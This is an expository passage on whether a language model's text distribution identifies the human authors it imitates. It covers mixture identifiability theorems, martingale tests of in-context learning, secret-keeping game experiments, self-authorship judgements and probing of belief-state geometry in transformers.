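
$$I_1+I_2+I_3\ge 2r+2$$

Two features are never enough to recover two or more authors, because a two-way table of probabilities can be factored in many ways. With more than three features, the investigator can bundle them into three groups and treat each group as one feature with many values. For yes-or-no features, this grouping shows that $2\lceil\log_2 r\rceil+1$ are enough to recover $r$ authors, where the brackets mean rounding up. For a million authors, 41 features are enough.

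This is far below the two million sentences in the worst case above, because 41 distinct features have $2^{41}$ combinations, each with its own probability, while 41 interchangeable sentences of two types have only 42 possible counts.

Having more equations than unknowns does not guarantee that the unknowns can be recovered. Allman, Matias and Rhodes recall a model with three classes and four yes-or-no features. It has 14 unknowns and 15 equations, one for each free probability. Infinitely many choices of the unknowns still give the same probabilities, because the distributions the model can produce fill only 13 dimensions.

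The 41-feature result is also "generic", meaning that it holds for all choices of the authors' habits except a set of measure zero, which a random choice would miss with probability one. The exceptions include mixtures in which two authors have exactly the same habits, since moving weight from one to the other doesn't change the distribution of the text. Allman, Matias and Rhodes reasonably take generic identifiability to be sufficient for most data analysis. But colleagues who follow one house style, or fans who copy a favourite columnist, deliberately write alike and so are close to the exceptions, and they are the people an investigator of authorship would most want to tell apart.

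In topic models, every document has its own blend of topics, and the topics can instead be identified using anchor words, each of which appears in only one topic. Ke, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Recent Advances in Text Analysis*, give the example of 2,246 news articles about politics, finance and crime, where "gunshot" could be an anchor for crime and "Nasdaq" for finance. If every topic has an anchor word and the blends vary enough between documents, only one set of topics fits.

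Arora, Ge and Moitra (2012), in *Learning Topic Models - Going beyond SVD*, explain why this works. Since "Nasdaq" occurs only in the finance topic, its expected frequency in an article is proportional to the article's weight on finance. The frequencies of the anchor words therefore show how each topic's weight varies across the collection. The investigator can then work out how much of any other word's frequency comes from each topic.

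Researchers disagree about how often real collections meet the condition. Chen and colleagues warn that applications can easily violate it, while *Prior-aware Dual Decomposition* (2017) cites a finding that most large topic models satisfy it. The second claim is believable for topics, because Arora, Ge and Moitra have in mind 50 to 100 topics and a dictionary of thousands of words, which leaves plenty of candidate anchors. *Anchor-Free Correlated Topic Modeling* (Huang, Fu and Sidiropoulos, 2016) replaces anchors with a milder condition that still guarantees a unique answer.

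An author's anchor would have to be something only that author ever writes. A vocabulary of tens of thousands of words is too small to provide a different anchor word for each of a million people. Longer phrases might work, but a phrase is no longer an anchor once someone else quotes it.

A weaker requirement, joint irreducibility, doesn't require authors to have private words. It holds if no combination of the authors' distributions with a negative coefficient is a valid distribution. Pairs of observations are then enough to recover the authors. Ritchie, Vandermeulen and Scott (2020) use this fact in *Consistent Estimation of Identifiable Nonparametric Mixture Models from Grouped Observations* and apply their method to the topics of tweets with as few as two words. Mixture 1 doesn't meet the requirement, because taking 1.1 times the author with chance 0.8 and subtracting 0.1 times the author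 with chance 0.2 gives a valid distribution with chance 0.86.

### How the assumptions fare with real writing

Independence is the first assumption to fail. A detective story stops being one when its sentences are shuffled, but an author who wrote sentences independently would be just as likely to produce either version.

If an author's sentences are not independent, solving the equations can give too many authors. Suppose one person starts with $a$ or $b$ at random and then repeats the type of the previous sentence with probability 0.68. This person writes $a$ with probability 0.5 and $aa$ with probability 0.34, as in Mixtures 1 and 2. The difference appears in sequences of three sentences, where $aab$ has probability 0.109 and $aba$ has probability 0.051. These would be equal if each author wrote sentences independently. An investigator who assumed independence and looked only at pairs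 would wrongly conclude that there were at least two authors.

Some kinds of dependence don't prevent recovery if we know their form. A Markov chain is a process in which each step depends only on the one before. *Learning Mixtures of Markov Chains with Quality Guarantees* (Spaeh and Tsourakakis, 2023) models the trails people leave when they browse websites as mixtures of these chains. Trails of three consecutive pages can be enough to recover every chain in the mixture, under conditions that include the website having at least twice as many pages as the mixture has chains. *Estimating finite mixtures of semi-Markov chains* (2018) gives the same ratio for almost all such mixtures.

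The alternator and the coin from Corielli's example are two Markov chains with a vocabulary of only two tokens, so the ratio excludes them. Texts of three tokens leave them ambiguous, but we can recover them from longer texts by recording only whether each token differs from the last. The alternator switches with probability 1 and the coin with probability 1/2, independently each time. A text of four tokens gives three of these observations, which is enough to identify two sources. The fussy coin and the blended authors matched the same predictions, but they are ruled out because their switches aren't independent.

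Recovering the authors that way required knowing in advance that switches were what to count. Nobody has an equivalent statistic for prose. In an essay, a sentence can depend on a definition several pages earlier, and the form of the dependence varies with the writer. If we allow any form of dependence, each author can again be an arbitrary distribution over documents, and the mixture is no longer unique.

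An alternative is to treat each whole document as one observation, which allows the sentences within it to depend on each other in any way. The investigator then needs several documents by the same person, written independently, and a label that links them. Most text on the web has no reliable label, since people post under changing usernames or none.

The Blog Authorship Corpus has an average of about 35 posts for each of its 19,320 bloggers. The worst-case bound is 38,639 posts per blogger, but three are enough if the bloggers' distributions over posts are linearly independent, which seems likely when there are so many possible posts. However, the theorem requires the exact probability of every possible triple of posts, and counting can't estimate these probabilities because nearly every post in such a collection occurs only once. Any practical method therefore has to assume that similar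 posts have similar probabilities, and its answer will depend partly on how it defines similarity.

Kruskal's theorem also assumes that the number of authors is known, as do Ritchie and colleagues, but for a large training corpus this number is unknown and enormous. In practice, an exact match can't be used to confirm a set of $m$ authors, because a trained network only approximates the distribution of its training text.

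Small errors matter more when the investigator allows for too many components. Nguyen and Wei review the case of mixtures of bell curves whose centres and widths are unknown. If the fitted mixture has one curve too many, the error in the recovered components can shrink as slowly as the eighth root of the amount of data, so halving the error can take 256 times as much data. With two curves too many, it can take 4,096 times as much. If the number of curves is unlimited and only their width is known, halving the error reached with a thousand observations takes about a trillion. Authors are more complicated than bell curves, so they are probably no easier to recover.

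Longer documents provide more observations per source. In the theory that Nguyen and Wei describe, these improve estimates of how each source behaves, but estimates of the weights improve only with the number of separate sources sampled. We could learn a lot about ten people from a thousand pages by each of them, but very little about how common such people are.

A writer may also switch between formal and casual registers, from one letter to another or within the same letter. A hidden Markov model can represent this by giving each writer several hidden states, each with its own habits, and random transitions between them. *Mixture of hidden Markov models for accelerometer data* (2019) proves that mixtures of such processes are generically identifiable once the sequences are long enough. In that model, a single observation doesn't identify the mixture, but the dependence between observations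 over time does. However, every component still follows the same simple rules, which describe motion-sensor data better than they describe writing.

The same device covers documents with several authors, if we read the hidden state as the person currently writing. With a million possible writers and a vocabulary of 10,000 words, Allman, Matias and Rhodes's bounds imply that five consecutive words would generically be enough. This result relies heavily on the assumption that each writer picks each word without looking at the last one. Without it, nobody could learn a million people's styles from five-word snippets, even with endless snippets.

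### Unique components that are not people

Even if all the assumptions held and the mixture were unique, its components would be patterns of writing. They would correspond to people only if each person had one pattern and no two people shared it.

In *From softmax mixture ensembles to mixtures of experts*, a talk on summarising collections of text, Bunea shows a topic model fitted to reviews. Its components include book adaptations, horror, TV shows and negative reviews. The first three are subjects and the fourth is a tone, and none is a reviewer. In a smaller experiment with 58 film reviews and 58 video game reviews, a model with two topics couldn't even recover the two kinds of review. Many of the films were based on games, so "game" and "movie" were common in both topics. Bunea separated the two kinds only after replacing words with numerical codes that depend on the surrounding text,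 so that "game" in a film review no longer counted as the same word as "game" in a game review. The components a model recovers therefore depend on how the investigator first represents the text.

Ke and colleagues found 11 topics in the abstracts of 83,331 papers from statistics journals, then described individual statisticians by how much weight they give each topic. In that analysis a person is a mixture of components, whereas in the mixture-of-authors picture people are the components.

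These models find topics because they are designed to. But the components in the theorems about independent writers need not be individual people either. The theorem gives the same two components for Mixture 1 whether the documents come from two people or from one person who picks one of two registers for each document, like the author who settled on heads or tails before starting.

Documents linked by author would distinguish these cases. If each component is a person, two documents by the same person both begin with $a$ with probability 0.34, because the same chance of $a$ applies to both. If one person picks a register afresh for each document, the probability is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

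Even when each person's documents are linked, only the combined weight of people who write alike is identifiable. Mixture 1, for example, could describe fifty people, half of them with each chance. As long as the weights in each half add up to 0.5, every text has the same probability, however the weight is divided within each half. The same is true of linked documents, because any two people in the same half would produce them with the same probabilities.

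## Whether a model's answers behave like a mixture

Nobody can write down the whole document distribution of a real language model, but anyone with access to the model can prompt it and sample its answers. Sampling can establish whether the answers fit a restricted kind of mixture, such as the mixtures of independent writers in the previous section. The restriction is necessary because every distribution has the two trivial decompositions, and so counts as a mixture without it.

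### The martingale property

Suppose a model is given $n$ items of the same kind, such as coin tosses or patients' outcomes, and predicts the next one. We then have the model generate a few more items, add them to the prompt, and have it predict again. If the model is a mixture of independent writers, the new prediction may differ from the old one in any single run, but its average over many runs will be the same, because the generated items contain no new information about who produced the real ones.

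Statisticians call this the martingale property. For every value $z$ and every $k\ge 1$,

$$p(x_{n+1}=z\mid x_1,\dots,x_n)=p(x_{n+k}=z\mid x_1,\dots,x_n)$$

The right-hand side averages the predictions the model makes after filling in the items between $n$ and $n+k$, over all the ways it might fill them in.

Mixture 1 from the previous section has two equally likely authors, who write a sentence of type $a$ with probabilities 0.2 and 0.8. After one $a$, the probability of another is 0.68. If the model generates the second sentence itself, it writes $a$ with probability 0.68, and its predicted probability that the third sentence is $a$ rises to 0.765. It writes $b$ with probability 0.32, and that prediction falls to 0.5. The average prediction is still 0.68. If the prediction rose to 0.85 after the generated $a$, the average would be 0.738, and the model's own output would have made it more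 confident on average.

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) illustrates the practical problem with a drug trial. Halfway through a trial of 100 patients, a company has a language model generate data for the other 50 to decide whether to continue. The order of the patients carries no information, but a model without the martingale property could make different predictions for patient 51 and patient 100.

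Every exchangeable sequence has the martingale property. By de Finetti's theorem, an infinite sequence is exchangeable exactly when it comes from a mixture of independent writers. A model that fails the martingale test on some kind of input is therefore not an exact mixture of independent writers on that input.

A model that fails the test could still be an exact mixture of other authors. A mixture of Corielli's alternator and coin fails when the two are equally likely. After a 0, the next token is 1 with probability 3/4, but the token after that is 1 with probability only 1/4, because the alternator switches back to 0. Human authors may well resemble the alternator in switching too often. If people who invent coin tosses avoid long runs, a model that imitated them perfectly would also fail.

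### Tests on language models

Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4. They used artificial data, so they knew how the items in each prompt were generated. Each model continued a list of items many times. The researchers checked whether the average drifted along the continuation, and whether an item was as closely associated with later items as with the next one. They ran the same procedure on a simple Bayesian model and checked whether the language models' results fell outside its 95% range.

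| Data | Items in the prompt | Items generated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0s and 1s, with a chance of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 for a 1 | 50 | 25 | Mostly within the range; GPT-4 was the main exception |
| The same | 50 | 100 | More frequent departures |
| Numbers from a bell curve centred on −1 | 100 | 50 | Clear departures in every model tested except GPT-3.5 |
| Patients' symptoms and diseases, in words | 80 | 40 | Departures in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 |

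Long continuations give a model more opportunities to go wrong. If it strays with probability 1% at each step, it will stray at least once in 22% of continuations of 25 items and in 63% of continuations of 100. Falck and colleagues raised this problem and so mostly tested short continuations. The failures on numbers drawn from a bell curve and on patient data are therefore stronger evidence than those on long strings of 0s and 1s.

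Falck and colleagues also measured how quickly the models' uncertainty about the chance of a 1 shrank as the prompt grew. It shrank too slowly in Llama 2 and GPT-3.5. The larger GPT-3 and Mistral, which had also done best on the 0s and 1s, came closer to the Bayesian rate. Falck and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 may have done worse there because developers had fine-tuned them to follow instructions. Such fine-tuning can't explain all the failures, since GPT-3 didn't have it and still clearly failed on the bell-curve numbers.

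These models are now old. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, tested Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B with multiple-choice questions instead of artificial data. They instructed the model to answer the same question repeatedly, adding each answer to the prompt, and read each option's probability directly from the model. On a commonsense question, Llama's average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then levelled off. Most of the drift disappeared when the list of answers started with five that the model had given independently.

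As Kim and colleagues note, levelling off is necessary for the martingale property but doesn't prove it. A model that picks 0 or 1 at random and then alternates between them is equally likely to write either at every position, so its averages never drift, yet each token completely determines the next.

Telling the model to keep answering also changed its answers. On the CommonsenseQA test, Llama's accuracy was 50% when it answered repeatedly and 78% when it answered each question once. Starting the list with five independent answers brought accuracy back to 78%. Without them, the probabilities settled but did not match the model's ordinary answers.

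Even networks trained specifically to make Bayesian predictions show some early drift. *Position* (2025), which favours such networks, describes predictions that become slightly too narrow over the first few steps and then stabilise.

A model could also pass the test without imitating anyone. For example, a program could start with a list of one $a$ and one $b$ and repeatedly add a copy of a randomly chosen entry. After it has added $n$ entries, $k$ of them $a$, the next is $a$ with probability $(k+1)/(n+2)$. This is the predictor from the previous section whose unique decomposition contains every possible independent writer. It has the martingale property exactly, although it only copies earlier entries. Kim and colleagues suspect that similar feedback stabilises language models, because the growing list of answers shows how varied the earlier ones were.

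### What long samples can recover

Where the martingale property does hold, Falck and colleagues point out that for sequences of 0s and 1s, sampled continuations identify the distribution over the underlying chances, while a single prediction doesn't. For example, Mixture 1 and a fair coin both give $a$ a probability of 0.5 at the start. But if we sample texts of a thousand sentences each, half of Mixture 1's texts will contain about 20% $a$ and the other half about 80%, while nearly all of the coin's will contain close to 50%.

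This is consistent with the earlier point that next-token probabilities determine the document distribution. Determining that distribution requires the predictions after every possible text, and a single prompt gives only one of those predictions. A long sample draws on the predictions after many different texts.

Aswadi and colleagues used this to examine small transformers trained on artificial data. They had a network continue an empty prompt many times and computed the share of 1s in each continuation. The distribution of these shares estimates the weights that the network gives to different coins before it has read anything. Repeating the procedure with a non-empty prompt estimates the posterior weights. For a network trained on coins whose chances of producing a 1 were spread evenly from 0 to 1, both the prior estimate and the posterior estimate after a prompt of 5 ones and 27 zeros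 were close to the exact Bayesian answer.

The method was less successful on prompts unlike the training data. In one task, a network had to infer the slope coefficients that relate inputs to outputs. On unfamiliar prompts, the recovered posterior matched neither a mixture over the training tasks nor a mixture over all possible tasks. Aswadi and colleagues couldn't tell whether the network was doing something else or its continuations weren't close enough to exchangeable for the method to work.

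It is not known whether the method would work on large language models. The drift that Falck and colleagues found is a reason for doubt, since it would partly determine the shares in a long continuation. Even a successful measurement would recover a distribution over independent writers, who need not correspond to individual people.

### Nearly equal models

A model that isn't an exact mixture of independent authors may still be close to one. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) measures the distance in code length. If a predictor gave probability $q$ to the item that came next, encoding that item takes $\log_2(1/q)$ bits. The distance is the number of extra bits needed to encode a text with the model instead of an ideal Bayesian mixture. This number can stay small even if the order of the items affects the model's predictions. When it is small, we can look for the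 authors in a mixture that the model approximates.

But two models separated by a small average distance can still differ greatly on rare texts. Suppose they differ only after a prompt that begins one document in a million. After that prompt, one model gives "yes" a probability of 99% and "no" 1%, while the other gives the reverse. The average distance between them is about 6.5 millionths of a bit per document, far too small to notice in an ordinary test of predictive accuracy.

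In a separate paper, *Position*, Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) demonstrated the problem with a tiny artificial language. Every text in it is a run of $a$s followed by the same number of $b$s, so two rules always hold: the numbers of $a$s and $b$s match, and no $a$ follows a $b$. The researchers trained a transformer on such texts and gave it eight-token prompts that broke the second rule. Averaged over 20 training runs, 43.7% of its completions still obeyed the first rule, compared with 0% before training.

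They also trained two other models, one with helpful extra examples and the other with misleading ones. All three models reached the same minimal loss on ordinary test texts, but their completions of the unusual prompts obeyed the matching rule at very different rates. No text in the language begins with such a prompt, so the training distribution gives it probability zero, and calculating the next-token probabilities would mean dividing zero by zero. A model can therefore fit the training distribution perfectly and still continue the prompt in any way. Reizinger and colleagues attribute the 43.7% to the network's inductive biases, meaning the patterns it tends to learn when the data allow several.

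Their second result covers prompts that are merely improbable, and it applies directly to mixtures. Language models can often learn a task from a few worked examples in the prompt, which is called in-context learning. One theory is that the training text is a mixture of hidden Markov models, each representing a different concept, and the examples in a prompt make the right concept more probable. Reizinger and colleagues prove that closeness to such a mixture doesn't guarantee in-context learning. However small a distance we allow, for every sufficiently long prompt some distribution within that distance of the mixture gives the wrong answer. Each added example makes the prompt less probable, so a wrong answer after it adds less and less to the average distance from the mixture.

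The proof doesn't show that training produces such models, and real language models do learn from examples. But it does mean we can't predict how a model will respond to an unusual prompt from its good fit to human writing alone. If we ask for a medieval monk's views on spreadsheets, two models that predict ordinary text equally well could answer like different writers.

### The game of twenty questions

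In twenty questions, one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it with yes-or-no questions. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, imagine a chatbot as the first player. The human gives up, and the chatbot names an object that fits all its earlier answers. If the human regenerates this reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well. That couldn't happen if the chatbot had chosen one object at the start and kept it.

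Shanahan and colleagues describe the possible objects as being in superposition, with each answer ruling some of them out. They think of the characters a chatbot might be playing in the same way. In the mixture formula, regenerating the reply draws another sample from the same posterior distribution.

Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*. They had four open-weight models choose a secret word in hangman, or a secret illness while playing a patient. After four turns they copied the conversation into separate branches. In one branch they asked for the secret. In the others they named five candidates, including the secret revealed in the first, and asked whether each was correct. A model passed if it confirmed only the secret it had revealed and hadn't given it away earlier.

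With only the visible conversation, the models passed in 2% to 26% of runs. When the researchers kept the models' private reasoning from turn to turn, the pass rate in hangman rose to 82% to 98%. It rose less reliably for the illnesses, where one model passed in only 16% of runs. Baldelli and colleagues also proved that a model with access to only the public conversation can't guarantee both that its secret stays fixed and that the conversation leaves more than one secret possible. If two secrets fit the conversation so far, the model's next reply has the same probabilities whichever one it is supposed to be keeping.

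However, a host doesn't need a fixed secret to play perfectly. *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* (Kocakir and Ugurdag, 2026) compares two ways to host a game in which the player guesses a five-digit number. One host picks a number at random before the game. The other picks no number and answers each guess as if the secret were drawn at random from the numbers that still fit the earlier answers. Every possible game is exactly as likely with one host as with the other. In simulations, the player needed an average of 5.92 guesses with either host.

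The two hosts correspond to two decompositions of one distribution. The first is a mixture of 27,216 sources, one for each permitted number, and the second is a single source in which the number is determined as the game proceeds. A record of finished games isn't enough to distinguish them, but regenerating a reply is, because the first host would give the same number again.

ChatGPT's voice mode did worse than either host. Kocakir and Ugurdag played five games against it in November 2026, and its answers began to contradict each other between the fourth and seventh turns in every game. When they gave up and asked for the number, it named one that contradicted its answers in four games and said it had forgotten in the other. This is a small sample from one account, but a superposition that always fits the earlier answers is clearly an idealisation.

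The regeneration test rules out a literal reading of the mixture formula, in which chance picks an author who then writes the whole document. When a model without private notes is halfway through a text, nothing outside the text records a choice of author, so two continuations of the same text may follow different authors. The test doesn't affect the formula, which only describes how often each text occurs.

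The test also can't identify the authors in the mixture. If a chatbot names a fox in half the regenerations and a badger in the other half, the split is as ambiguous as the one between "City" and "United" in the football example. Naming the same animal every time wouldn't prove that it had been chosen in advance, because the model might just give that animal a high probability. Shanahan and colleagues take no position on whether a model explicitly represents the characters in the superposition.

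### Asking the model who wrote a text

We could also ask a model directly which humans it imitates. We couldn't check its answer, but researchers have tried simpler questions about authorship whose answers they knew.

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked six open-weight base models and their fine-tuned versions whether German texts (chat messages, newspaper passages and textbook summaries) came from a human or an AI. Laubrock also trained probes, simple classifiers that take a network's internal activations as input, to make the same judgement. The probes separated human from AI texts well, but the models' own answers did not. In many cases, the models rated the human texts as more AI-like than the AI texts. A general reluctance to answer "AI" can't explain this reversal, because it would lower the scores of all the texts alike.

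The networks therefore contained the information but didn't use it properly in their answers. Training after the base stage made the average slightly worse, reducing the separation between the scores of human and AI texts by 0.34 standard deviations. A classifier that counted words and word pairs also separated the texts well, so the probes may have picked up fairly superficial differences in wording.

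Large commercial models had a similar problem in a pilot study. GPT-5.4 labelled at most 7% of its own chat messages as AI, and Claude Opus 4.6 at most 14%. Claude's confidence ratings still tended to rank the AI messages as more AI-like, so some information about who wrote the messages affected its output even when its yes-or-no answers were wrong.

A small amount of training can also change such answers. Laubrock fine-tuned a base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations, with and without about 2,000 correctly labelled news texts. The labelled texts improved its judgements of newspaper passages and textbook summaries but reversed its judgements of chat messages. A model's answer to a question about authorship may therefore depend on which examples its developers included.

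The answers also depend on the persona. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026), Llama 3.1 70B Instruct wrote one-sentence summaries of news articles as various characters, then judged whether "me" or someone else had written them. As the ordinary Assistant, it gave "me" a probability of about 0.85 to 0.88 for its own summaries and a similar probability for the base model's. It gave 0.89 for summaries it had written as a librarian, but only 0.05 for those it had written as a pirate. The judgements weren't symmetrical between characters. As a pirate, the model gave "me" a probability of 0.97 for the dragon's summaries, while as a dragon it gave only 0.30 for the pirate's.

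One network had written all the pirate, dragon and librarian summaries, so "me" in these answers can't simply mean the network. G. suggests that the model compares how well the current persona predicts the text with how well the Assistant would predict it. The evidence is correlational, and G. did not trace the computation inside the network. If the suggestion is right, the answers measure how much a text resembles the current persona's writing. An answer to "Which humans do you imitate?" would likewise come from whichever persona the prompt had brought out, and it could be plausible for that persona without accurately describing the training text.

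## What networks trained on known sources represent

Researchers who create the training text know exactly which authors wrote it. After training, they can search the network's activations for traces of those authors. Samples of the network's text can't provide this kind of evidence.

### An encyclopedia with three types of author

In 2022, Andreas built a toy encyclopedia with three types of author. A-type authors believe one set of propositions, B-type authors a different set, and O-type authors everything in both, including the contradictions. Each article lists ten propositions by a single author, and each type wrote about a third of the 10,000 articles. Andreas trained an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads one token at a time and carries a memory forward, on these articles. Nothing in the training text showed who had written each one.

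Of the articles the trained network produced, 31% were consistent with an A-type author, 33% with a B-type author and 36% only with an O-type author. Andreas then trained a linear probe to identify the author's type from the network's memory at the fifth token of an article. The probe was right for 98% of new articles.

This is about as well as any reader could do. Suppose the two sets of propositions are equally large and don't overlap, and each proposition takes one token. An O-type author then has a 1 in 16 chance of drawing the first five propositions from the same set, and nobody could tell that opening from one by an author who believes the propositions in that set. Since a third of the authors are O-type, even a perfect reader is wrong 1 time in 48, an accuracy of 97.9%.

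Andreas also intervened on the memory and showed that its information about the author affects what the network writes. When the network started from the average memory for A-type articles, it wrote A-type text 89% of the time and O-type text otherwise. Some of the O-type text may come from the averaging, because early in an A-type article a perfect reader can't yet rule out an O-type author. Averaged over the ten positions, such a reader gives an O-type author about 8% of the weight.

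Radford and colleagues (2017), whose experiment Andreas reviews, trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews and found that a single unit tracked sentiment. The unit's value predicted whether a review's rating was good or bad with 92% accuracy, and holding it at one extreme or the other made generated reviews favourable or unfavourable. The unit distinguishes pleased customers from displeased ones but doesn't identify individual customers.

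### Predictive states

*Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues, 2025) defines two texts as being in the same predictive state if every possible continuation, of any length, has the same probability after both. A perfect predictor has to distinguish different predictive states but can discard everything else about the text. A network can therefore predict well without remembering the whole text or identifying its author.

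In Corielli's example of the alternator and the coin, the texts 00, 011 and 11010 each contain the same token twice in a row, so only the coin could have written them. The rest of each text will be fair coin flips, so all three are in the same predictive state. The empty text is in a different state, even though 0 and 1 are equally likely to come next both there and after 00. The next two tokens will differ from each other with probability 3/4 after the empty text and 1/2 after 00.

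Riechers and colleagues trained transformers on several artificial sources, including mixtures in which a single source generates each sequence. They calculated the curve of a perfect predictor's average uncertainty as it reads more tokens, and found that the transformers' loss at each position approached this curve during training. For the alternator and the coin, the curve starts at 1 bit for the first token, then falls to 0.81, 0.74 and 0.67 bits. It levels off at 0.5 bits because the alternator becomes fully predictable while the coin stays random.

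The curve depends only on the distribution of the text, so it is the same for every decomposition into authors. A network that matches it uses the evidence in the text well, but it could do so while representing any set of authors or none.

### Predictive states inside a transformer

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked for the predictive states themselves. Their main test used Mess3, a hidden Markov model with three hidden states and a three-letter alphabet. The hidden states are like three writers who share a keyboard and each have a favourite letter.

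*Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (Riechers, Elliott and Shai, 2025) later used settings in which the current writer keeps the keyboard with probability 0.9 and passes it to each of the others with probability 0.05. Whoever then has it types their favourite letter with probability 0.85 and each other letter with probability 0.075.

A reader who knows these rules starts by giving each writer a weight of 1/3. If the first letter is *a*, the weights become 0.85, 0.075 and 0.075. If the second letter is also *a*, the first writer's weight rises to 0.97, but if it is *b*, the weights become 0.36, 0.59 and 0.05. In general, if $\eta$ is the row of current weights and the next letter is $x$, the new weights are

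$$\eta'=\frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf 1}$$

Entry $(i,j)$ of the table $T^{(x)}$ is the probability that the keyboard goes from writer $i$ to writer $j$, who then types $x$. The symbol $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones, so the division makes the weights add up to one. The formula is Bayes' rule, extended to allow the writer to change.

If we plot each set of weights as a point in a triangle, the points for all possible texts form a fractal, a pattern that contains smaller copies of itself. Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on the letters alone and recorded its residual stream, a list of 64 numbers that each layer reads and adds to. A linear regression from those numbers to the three weights reproduced the fractal.

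They also checked that the regression hadn't simply forced the data into the expected shape. A regression fitted to 20% of the texts still worked on the other 80%. When they shuffled the points among the texts, the regression mapped every text to the centre of the triangle.

Another process repeatedly writes two random bits followed by a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. It has 36 predictive states, many of which give the same probabilities for the next token. Distances between the states inside the transformer closely followed the distances between the true states, with an $R^2$ of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit. Differences in next-token probabilities explained the transformer's distances much less well, with an $R^2$ of 0.31. The network had therefore kept information that mattered only for later tokens. This information was spread over several layers and was not all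 in the last one, which needs only what affects the next token.

### Processes that no finite set of hidden writers can produce

In Mess3, the predictive state is a set of weights on three hidden writers. For some processes, no finite number of hidden writers is enough. In 2025, Riechers, Elliott and Shai trained networks on such processes, which they call "quantum" and "post-quantum". The names describe the set of possible memory states that the smallest exact predictor needs, and the networks and training data were ordinary.

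With three hidden writers, that set is a triangle, and each corner represents certainty about one writer. More writers add more corners, but the number is always finite. For a quantum memory, the set can instead be a disc, with every point on the rim representing certainty about something. For a post-quantum memory, it can have other shapes. In all these cases, the next-token probabilities depend linearly on the memory's position within the shape.

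The example of a quantum process, Bloch Walk, has four tokens, and its memory is a point $(x,z)$ in a disc of radius 1. With the settings in the experiments, the next token has these probabilities:

$$p(0)=0.25+0.069z,\qquad p(1)=0.25-0.069z$$

$$p(2)=0.25+0.069x,\qquad p(3)=0.25-0.069x$$

The memory starts at the centre, where all four tokens are equally likely. A 0 moves it to $z=0.27$, and another 0 moves it to $z=0.51$, so each 0 makes a further 0 slightly more likely. Two numbers are enough to predict the process perfectly, but a hidden Markov model would need infinitely many states. The post-quantum example, the Moon process, also needs two numbers, although no finite hidden Markov model or finite quantum memory can produce it.

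The researchers compared the angles between the memories of different texts with the corresponding angles recovered from the networks. As a competing model, they used a simplified one that retains only the last three tokens. The ranges in the table cover a transformer and an LSTM.

| Process | Smallest exact memory | $R^2$ for that memory | $R^2$ for the three-token model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mess3 | Weights on three hidden states | 0.99–1.00 | 0.50–0.88 |
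| Bloch Walk (quantum) | Point in a disc | 0.99–1.00 | 0.42–0.56 |
| Moon (post-quantum) | Point in another curved shape | 0.99–1.00 | 0.36 |

Two other types of network learned the same shapes, while untrained networks fitted them poorly. But the three-token model is a weak comparison, because it often represents two texts as either identical or completely unrelated and so could hardly have matched a smooth arrangement. A hidden Markov model with more states might have fitted better.

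The networks also processed only eight tokens at a time. A finite hidden Markov model can reproduce any distribution over eight-token texts exactly, because it can use a separate hidden writer for each text. The experiment therefore shows that the networks learned a compact description, but it doesn't rule out a finite list of writers as an explanation of their training data.

*Identifiability and minimality bounds of quantum and post-quantum models* (Riechers and Elliott, 2025) explains why different networks might arrive at the same compact description. Infinitely many models can produce the same text, but the smallest linear memory that can produce it is unique, apart from the choice of coordinates. Two models produce the same text exactly when they reduce to the same smallest memory.

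The distribution of the text determines a unique memory, but that memory need not be a list of authors. It is unique partly because its coordinates can be negative and don't have to be probabilities of anything. If we require them to be weights on hidden writers, uniqueness is no longer guaranteed, and Bloch Walk would need infinitely many writers.

### One memory, many sets of weights

When a network's memory contains the weights for one set of authors, it also contains the weights for other sets. Let $w$ be the weight of Corielli's alternator after some text, and suppose every text is four tokens long. If we replace the coin with the fussy coin, which never writes a perfectly alternating text, the alternator's weight is always $\tfrac98w$. If we instead use the two blended authors, the weight of the one who is mostly alternator is always $\tfrac14+\tfrac12w$.

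If a linear probe can recover $w$ from a network's activations, we can multiply its output by one constant and add another to get a probe that fits either of the other weights equally well.

The same holds for any merging or blending of authors. In the earlier notation, $w_s$ are the old authors' weights before any text, $v_j$ are the new authors' weights, and $B_{js}$ is the probability that new author $j$ writes as old author $s$. After a text $x$, the new weights are

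$$v_j(x)=\sum_s\frac{v_jB_{js}}{w_s}\,w_s(x)$$

The fractions don't depend on the text, so the new weights are a fixed linear function of the old ones. In Andreas's encyclopedia, we could replace the A-type and B-type authors with a single partisan who picks a side for each article. A linear probe could then compute the partisan's weight by adding the two original weights.

### A hidden source in ordinary prose

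Artificial letters and bits are far simpler than human writing. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, tried to hide a known source in text closer to real language. Google's language model Gemma 2 2B wrote ordinary-looking text while Jerpelea added one of eight small changes to its internal activations at every token. The eight changes formed a ring, and from one token to the next the active change stayed the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise switched to one of its two neighbours. Jerpelea then trained a new 110-million-parameter transformer on 400,000 of the resulting documents.

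A perfect reader, who knows the ring and how each change affects Gemma's probabilities, would identify the active change 76.2% of the time. A probe of the new network identified it 57.7% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random guessing, and fit the perfect reader's full set of weights with an $R^2$ of 0.49. The network had therefore picked up the hidden source, but much less completely than in the experiments with tiny alphabets.

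Jerpelea also trained a network on text in which the active change could be followed by any of the other seven, so there was no ring to learn. On the same documents, its probe was right 52% of the time, with an $R^2$ of 0.41. Most of the original score therefore comes from recognising the individual changes, and only a little from having learned their order. The two networks scored the same before the first switch in each document, where having learned the ring doesn't help.

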